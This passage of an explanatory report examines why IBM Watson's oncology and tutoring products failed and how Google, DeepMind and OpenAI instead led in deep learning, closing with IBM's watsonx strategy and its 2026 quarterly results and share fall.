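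After nearly six years of this work, the product covered seven types of cancer. It was also hard to keep up to date. When the guidelines for metastatic lung cancer changed within a week, the doctors had to add new literature and new cases.

Most studies of the product measured how often it agreed with local doctors. A Danish hospital decided not to buy it after finding agreement in only about 33% of cases. The systematic review *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* covers 26 studies from five countries, with agreement ranging from 23.2% to 95.83%. High agreement may only mean that the local doctors practice much as doctors in New York do, and it doesn't measure whether patients do better.

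Hospitals could adapt the system, but doctors at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand, who used Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer, saw little point in adding these to Watson just so it could return the same advice. The adapted version was much more useful at a hospital in Mongolia that had no cancer specialists. Doctors there followed its suggestions nearly 100% of the time.

IBM also spent more than $4 billion on companies that held medical data, billing records and images for hundreds of millions of patients. These purchases might have eased the data shortage that Chin described, but they came too late for her project and did not save the cancer products. By 2021 IBM had shelved Watson for Oncology and a related product for genetics. In 2022 it sold its Watson Health business to a private equity firm, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*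 notes, and the business became a company called Merative.

### A tutor that bored its students

Satya Nitta, a researcher at IBM, persuaded the company to put more than $100 million into a Watson tutor for schoolchildren and students. He worked with 130 technologists, and the project's partners included the publisher Pearson and the makers of *Sesame Street* (Toppo, 2024, *A Cautionary AI tale*). The tutor asked students to answer in their own words, but some just typed "IDK" ("I don't know") and others gave shorter and shorter answers. The team found little or no effect on learning, and by 2017 the project was essentially over.

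Nitta takes nearly all the blame. He thinks he underestimated how much learning depends on engagement between people, and he still considers long-term tutoring "a terrible use of AI". By his account, a better language model would not have saved the project.

Kristen DiCerbo, who worked on it at Pearson, remembers a more technical problem. About 20 of her colleagues trained Watson on thousands of student answers to textbook questions. It seemed to work at first, but whenever a student asked something unexpected, it had no answer or gave a nonsensical one. When she tried an early version of ChatGPT in 2022, she saw at once that it could hold a conversation. Her account is better evidence than the cancer projects that Watson's technology was itself a handicap, because the task was mostly to handle language. However, both she and Nitta have a stake in other AI products. Nitta left to found a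 company whose AI helps teachers with routine tasks, and DiCerbo now works at Khan Academy, which offers an AI tutor. She agrees with Nitta that an AI tutor can't replace a human one.

### What analysts said in 2017

In July 2017 James Kisner and two colleagues at Jefferies published a skeptical report on Watson. They called Watson one of the most complete platforms on the market but thought the consulting work would put customers off. That consulting was also going to supply much of Watson's revenue. Kisner described Watson as "a finicky eater" because IBM was so exacting about how clients prepared their data (Feldman, 2017, *Financial Analyst Takes Critical Look at IBM Watson*).

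Kisner doubted that IBM would earn back its investment. The company had spent $15 billion on what it called cognitive computing from 2010 through 2015, plus $5 billion on acquisitions, but it did not publish Watson's revenue or its share of the spending, so Kisner had to guess. Jefferies also judged IBM to be "outgunned in the war for AI talent", partly because Amazon had more than ten times as many AI job openings. Feldman rightly objects that Google had fewer openings than IBM, yet was widely considered a leader in the field.

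ARK suggested that Watson's 25,000 training questions were too few for a large neural network. AlexNet, which won an image recognition contest in 2012, had learned from 1.2 million images. Yet ARK called Watson "surprisingly relevant" because IBM could replace individual components with neural networks. IBM could do this, but the systems that overtook DeepQA left out most of its components, so replacing them one at a time would not have been enough.

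Both firms were writing for investors. WRAL TechWire's *Big trouble ahead for IBM?* (2017) reported that Jefferies rated the stock "underperform" and cut its price target from $135 to $125. Jefferies' argument about consulting costs has held up well, and it would have applied to any kind of AI IBM was selling.

### Arvind Krishna's explanation

In a February 2025 TIME interview, *How IBM CEO Arvind Krishna Is Thinking About AI and Quantum Computing*, Perrigo asked Krishna, IBM's chief executive since 2020, why the company had taken a back seat in AI. Krishna answered that IBM's mistake was building "monolithic" systems to attack problems like cancer without understanding hospitals or their regulators. In a later interview, Masters of Scale's *IBM's $10 billion bet on what comes after AI*, he listed three mistakes with Watson: IBM built complete applications when it should have built components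 that others could use; it started with health care, perhaps the hardest industry; and it had nobody who knew how to sell to doctors or deal with the Food and Drug Administration.

Krishna's account fits what happened at MD Anderson and Sloan Kettering. It is also convenient for him, because the decisions he criticizes were made under his predecessor, and selling components is close to what IBM does now. It explains Watson's business failure much better than it explains why other companies led in deep learning, since IBM could have lost money on cancer software while its researchers built the best language models.

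Krishna also told TIME that in 2020 IBM considered putting all its AI investment into one very large model and decided against it. He reasoned that running costs rise with the square of a model's size, so a model with a trillion weights would cost 10,000 times as much to run as one with 10 billion, and few businesses would pay that for a 1% improvement. But the cost of running an ordinary transformer rises roughly in proportion to its size, so the difference would be closer to 100 times. Training costs come closer to rising with the square, because developers usually train larger models on more text. The improvement could also be far more than 1%, as the T5 experiments showed that same year. Krishna's argument is stronger for narrow industrial tasks, such as controlling a blast furnace, where a small specialized model may well be the better choice.

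### IBM's wider decline, and a test in 2021

Watson did not cause IBM's decline. When STAT investigated Watson in 2017, IBM's revenue had already fallen for 21 consecutive quarters. The fall therefore began in 2012, about two years before IBM started selling Watson for Oncology. Krishna told Masters of Scale that IBM also missed public cloud computing, and that it tends to miss such changes because they don't fit its business model, not because it lacks the knowledge.

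Watson's technology also continued to improve. For Lohr's article in 2021, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence compared Watson-branded language tools with those of Amazon, Microsoft and Google on standard tasks, such as identifying the people and places in a sentence or judging its sentiment. Watson did as well as the others and sometimes better. "I was quite surprised," said Oren Etzioni, the institute's chief executive. IBM said it had 40,000 Watson customers, more than twice as many as four years earlier, with many using it for routine work such as customer service.

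So by 2021, IBM was selling competitive tools for labeling text. The comparison did not cover writing text or answering open-ended questions, which GPT-3 could already do in 2020.

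## What did Google, DeepMind and OpenAI do that IBM did not?

IBM's speech researchers were among the first to make deep learning work on large vocabularies. The company also bought a startup that used neural networks, and a team at IBM Watson published a form of self-attention three months before Google published the transformer. But IBM mostly used neural networks as parts of individual tools, and it never built its plans around one large, general model the way OpenAI did.

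### IBM's speech researchers

*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) presented the shared views of four research groups, at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. Most speech recognizers of the time used an older statistical model to judge how well each short slice of a recording matched each possible speech sound. The groups replaced that model with a deep neural network. The table shows the percentage of words each system got wrong.

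| Group | Recordings | Hours of training data | Older model | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Telephone conversations | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| IBM | Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Google | Voice Input on phones | 5,870 | 16.0% | 12.3% |
| Google | YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |

(For Voice Input, Google's older model had far more training data than the network did.)

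IBM's improvement was the smallest, partly because its older system was already so good. Its researchers had refined their hand-designed features over several stages, and they gave the network those same features. Hinton and colleagues mention evidence that such refinements help deep networks less than shallow ones, probably because deep networks learn suitable features anyway.

IBM also tried using a network only to supply features to the older model. This cut the error rate from 18.8% to 17.5% with 50 hours of recordings, but only from 16.0% to 15.5% with 430 hours. Someone at IBM could reasonably have concluded that deep learning was a modest improvement that mattered less as data grew. Google's Voice Input result, which used more than 100 times as much data as IBM's smaller test, was evidence against that conclusion.

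Google could also use the result more directly, because it tested its network on speech from a live service for dictating searches and messages, where fewer errors meant a better product right away. IBM's 50 hours of speech came from 1996 and 1997 news broadcasts. IBM did not offer neural speech recognition on its cloud platform until 2015.

### AlchemyAPI

AlchemyAPI, the startup IBM bought in 2015, sold developers neural network tools for labeling images and for finding names, topics and sentiment in text. IBM later made the text tools part of Watson Natural Language Understanding and the image tools part of Watson Visual Recognition.

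This deep learning reached customers as a ready-made service that did narrow jobs, such as deciding whether a review was positive. IBM could run such a service well without building a model that could write an answer or take on a task nobody had trained it for.

### Self-attention at IBM Watson

IBM came closest to the technology behind large language models in March 2017. In *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding*, Lin, Feng and colleagues (2017) looked for a better way to turn a sentence into numbers that a program could classify. Zhouhan Lin did the work as an intern at IBM Watson, with five IBM researchers and Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer in Montreal.

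Their system first runs a recurrent network over the sentence. Such a network processes words in order, and it produces a list of numbers for each one. A small second network then gives every word a weight, and the weights add up to 1:

$$A=\text{softmax}\big(W_2\tanh(W_1H^{T})\big),\qquad M=AH$$

*H* holds the lists for all the words, and training determines the values in *W*₁ and *W*₂. Softmax is the formula language models use to turn scores into probabilities. Each row of *A* is one set of weights, and *M* holds the resulting weighted sums. For the review "The waiter was kind but the food was awful", one row might put most of its weight on "awful" and another on "kind".

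The team tested the method by having it predict the number of stars given in Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops. It got 64.21% right, compared with about 62% for two other neural methods. The task was similar to the sentiment analysis that IBM was already selling, but it is unclear whether IBM ever used the method in a product.

### What the transformer added

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, cite the IBM paper as one of four earlier successes with self-attention. Their own formula looks similar:

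$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

For each word, the network calculates three lists of numbers, called a query (*Q*), a key (*K*) and a value (*V*). It multiplies one word's query by another word's key to get a score for how much the first should draw on the second. It divides the scores by the square root of the lists' length, *d*ₖ, to keep them from growing too large. A softmax function then turns the scores into weights, and the output is a weighted sum of the values.

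In the IBM system, the weight matrix *W*₂ is the same for every sentence and produces a few summaries of the whole sentence. The transformer calculates a separate set of weights for each word and repeats this in each layer.

The transformer also drops the recurrent network, which has to finish one word before starting the next and so needs 50 steps in a row for a 50-word sentence. A self-attention layer handles all 50 words in a fixed number of steps, which suits graphics processors because they do many calculations at once. In 2012 Hinton and colleagues had written that the biggest disadvantage of deep networks was the difficulty of spreading training over many machines. The transformer removed one important bottleneck for text, which later made it practical to train far larger models.

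The larger version scored 28.4 on a standard test of English-to-German translation, more than two points above the best earlier systems. The score, called BLEU, measures how closely a program's translation matches human ones. Training took 3.5 days on one machine with eight graphics processors, using 4.5 million sentence pairs from a standard research collection.

IBM could easily have afforded that machine. Testing "countless model variants" added to the cost of the final training run, but the total would still have been small next to what IBM was spending on Watson. So a lack of money or private data doesn't explain why this advance came from Google. Google had a large group of people working on neural networks, and its translation service stood to benefit from the work.

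### Four organizations compared

| | IBM | Google | DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research leaders | Separate teams for speech, language and Watson | Google Brain, a deep learning group that Hinton joined in 2013 | Founders who wanted to build general AI | Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton |
| Purchases or funding | AlchemyAPI, medical data companies | Hinton's company, DeepMind | Google, from 2014 | Donors, then Microsoft from 2019 |
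| Computing power | Its own servers and cloud | Its own data centers and AI chips | Google's | Mostly Microsoft's from 2019 |
| Data | Clients' documents, medical records | Web pages, searches, speech, video | Games that a computer can simulate | Books and web text |
| Product that gained from better models | Tools for businesses | Search, translation, voice | None of its own at first | None until 2020 |

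Google made its most important early purchase in 2013, a few months after AlexNet won its image recognition contest. It bought the tiny company that Geoffrey Hinton had set up with Alex Krizhevsky and Sutskever, his two students on AlexNet. Google reportedly paid $44 million, and the other reported bidders were Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind. IBM was not among them, although its researchers had just written a paper with Hinton.

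Google's products also generated data that helped improve them. When people used its voice service, they supplied more of the kind of speech it had to recognize. The data IBM worked with usually belonged to a client and, as the cancer projects showed, was often of little use to the next client.

### What IBM spent its money on

The two companies' annual reports show how their spending diverged. The figures are in billions of dollars, rounded to the nearest billion.

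| | IBM 2011 | Google 2011 | IBM 2014 | Google 2014 | IBM 2019 | Google 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 26 |
| Buildings and equipment | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 2 | 24 |
| Buying back shares | 15 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 1 | 18 |

(The 2019 figures are for Alphabet, Google's parent company.)

In 2011, the year Watson won Jeopardy!, IBM spent more on research than Google did. In 2019, Google spent about four times as much as IBM. From 2010 through 2014, IBM spent roughly $70 billion buying back its own shares, more than 100 times the highest reported price Google paid for DeepMind. IBM's balance sheet for June 2026 lists $170.9 billion of its own shares at cost, about five times its stockholders' equity (IBM, 2026).

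Google bought back more shares than IBM in 2019, so buybacks alone don't explain why IBM fell behind in AI. Google still had plenty left for research because its revenue had grown from $38 billion to $162 billion, while IBM's had shrunk from $107 billion to $77 billion. Research spending rose slightly as a share of revenue at both companies, from about 6% to 8% at IBM and from 14% to 16% at Google. The research figures cover everything from mainframes to self-driving cars, so they don't measure spending on AI.

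The decisive early work was cheap, so the gap in equipment spending probably mattered more after 2018, when developers began training much larger models.

### A game victory with a reusable method

DeepMind is the fairest comparison with Watson because it also became famous by winning a game in public. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the company in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one.

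AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves and another to estimate who would win from a given position. The first learned from millions of positions in human games and then improved by playing against versions of itself. During a match, a search program used both networks to look ahead along the most promising lines of play.

In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without any human games. It started with only the rules, learned by playing itself, and became stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. A more general program, AlphaZero, then learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by the same method. In 2024 DeepMind applied the approach to mathematical proofs with AlphaProof, which helped the company reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

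IBM had also applied DeepQA to a new set of questions, but specialists had to add components to make it work well on them, whereas DeepMind's researchers could improve their system by removing specialized parts.

AlphaGo might not have done better than Watson in a hospital, because Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games against itself. Nobody can simulate millions of cancer patients and see which ones live longer. IBM was also trying to sell Watson from the start, while DeepMind didn't have to sell AlphaGo. DeepMind lost about £470 million in 2018, and Google covered the losses.

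### OpenAI's decision to scale up

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and Sutskever left Google to lead its research. In 2018 OpenAI used Google's transformer design to build GPT-1, a model with 117 million weights. It pretrained the model to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books, which took a month on eight graphics processors. After further training for each task, GPT-1 beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 language tests.

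GPT-2 followed in 2019 with 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI tested it without any extra training for particular tasks, and it answered only about 4% of the questions in the Natural Questions benchmark correctly. A company that wanted a product to sell to banks would have had good reason to stop the work at that point.

OpenAI instead measured what happened as models grew. In January 2020 its researchers reported that the average prediction error *L* fell smoothly as the number of weights *N* rose, provided that the model had enough text and computing power:

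$$L(N)\propto N^{-0.076}$$

By this formula, a model with ten times as many weights has only about 16% less error, but the pattern held over a very wide range of sizes. So before paying to train a much larger model, OpenAI could forecast that it would predict text better, but not which abilities would come with that improvement.

GPT-3, more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, appeared a few months later and raised the score on Natural Questions to 29.9%. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and built the computers used to train the model. IBM turned down a similar investment in 2020.

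GPT-3 tended to continue a piece of text even when the user wanted it to follow an instruction. OpenAI trained later versions on examples that people had written and on people's rankings of the models' answers. In November 2022 it released one of these versions as ChatGPT, with a simple chat page.

### Google had everything and still came second

Google had invented the transformer, employed many of the best researchers, designed its own AI chips and held a copy of much of the web. By 2021 it had a conversational language model, LaMDA. Yet it did not open a chatbot to the public until 2023, after ChatGPT had become widely popular. So talent, money, data and computing power can't fully explain why OpenAI did it first.

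Google had more to lose than OpenAI, which had no search business to protect. False answers could damage trust in Google's search engine, and people who got a direct answer might click on fewer advertisements. These motives are plausible, but it is hard to tell how much each one mattered inside Google.

In 2018 Eric Lehman, an engineer who worked on Google's search engine, warned in an internal email that deep learning could erase advantages the company had spent years building. Search depended on Google's long experience with ranking pages and on its records of what users clicked. A rival with a well-pretrained network might need much less of either. The email later became public in the US government's antitrust case against Google.

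One engineer's email suggests that a company can fall behind even when people inside it understand the new technology, though it does not show what Google's executives believed. IBM also had people who understood neural networks. Its Watson business, like Google's search business, depended on years of specialized work that a general model could make less valuable.

### watsonx and other companies' models

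In 2023, IBM launched watsonx, a platform on which businesses build and run AI models. It also develops its own language models, called Granite, which are mostly much smaller than the leading ones and cheaper to run. In January 2026, IBM told investors that clients could also choose models from other companies, including Meta and Mistral. Its programming assistant, Bob, divides work among Anthropic's Claude, Mistral's models and Granite. More than 20,000 IBM employees were using Bob and reported productivity gains averaging 45%, although people's own estimates of such gains are not very reliable.

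IBM has therefore largely stopped competing to build the most capable model. It earns money by helping companies use models, whoever made them. By the end of 2025 its "generative AI book of business" had passed $12.5 billion, of which more than $10.5 billion was consulting.

According to IBM's *2025 Annual Report*, that total combines software sales, the annual value of new software subscriptions and signed consulting contracts, all since the count began, so it is not a revenue figure. IBM first reported it in 2023 and stopped after January 2026, saying that AI had become part of everything it sold. IBM's total revenue in 2025 alone was $67.5 billion.

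watsonx is now one of several AI platforms at the company. Kovar (2026), in *IBM’s Enterprise AI Bet Is Paying Off*, reports that Krishna listed four in October 2026: Confluent for live data, watsonx for building software and running AI agents, HashiCorp and Apptio for security and costs, and Red Hat for running programs on different kinds of computers. Phil Godwin, president of a Dallas company that resells IBM products, told Kovar that customers were having success with Bob but that "we're not doing much with watsonx". Krishna counts Bob as part of watsonx, so the name seems to confuse even people who sell it. Godwin's firm mostly sells hardware, however, and other resellers may do more with the platform.

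### The share fall of July 2026

IBM's shares fell 25% on July 14, 2026, after it released early figures for the second quarter. Revenue had risen 1% to $17.2 billion, short of the $17.9 billion Wall Street had expected, Nusca (2026) reported in Fortune. The shares were down as much as 26% that day, their largest intraday drop since at least 1968, according to Axios' *This "will rattle many"* (2026).

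The shortfall came mainly from mainframes, the large computers that banks and other big organizations use for transactions, and from the software that runs on them. In *Arvind Krishna's Letter to IBM Investors*, Krishna (2026) explained that clients had rushed to buy servers, storage and memory in the last weeks of June, before prices rose. He also admitted that IBM had reacted too slowly and that many large deals had not closed on time, which accounted for most of the shortfall.

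The final results fit this account. Mainframe revenue fell 42%, while revenue from IBM's other servers and storage rose 37%. Some of the mainframe decline was normal, because sales had been exceptionally high after a new model came out in 2025. Axios describes a wider trend of companies moving their budgets from conventional software to data centers and the use of AI models. The AI boom may therefore have hurt IBM that quarter, but the fall in its shares is not evidence about Watson, whose failures came years earlier.

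IBM (2026) reported a better third quarter, with revenue of $17.1 billion, up 5%. Software revenue rose 8% and consulting revenue was flat. AI projects made up about 30% of consulting revenue and 35% of the work clients had ordered but IBM had not yet done. 鲍 (2026), in *IBM三季度软件收入增长8%撑起业绩，AI咨询占比提升*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, points out that these projects may be replacing ordinary consulting work, since total consulting revenue did not grow.
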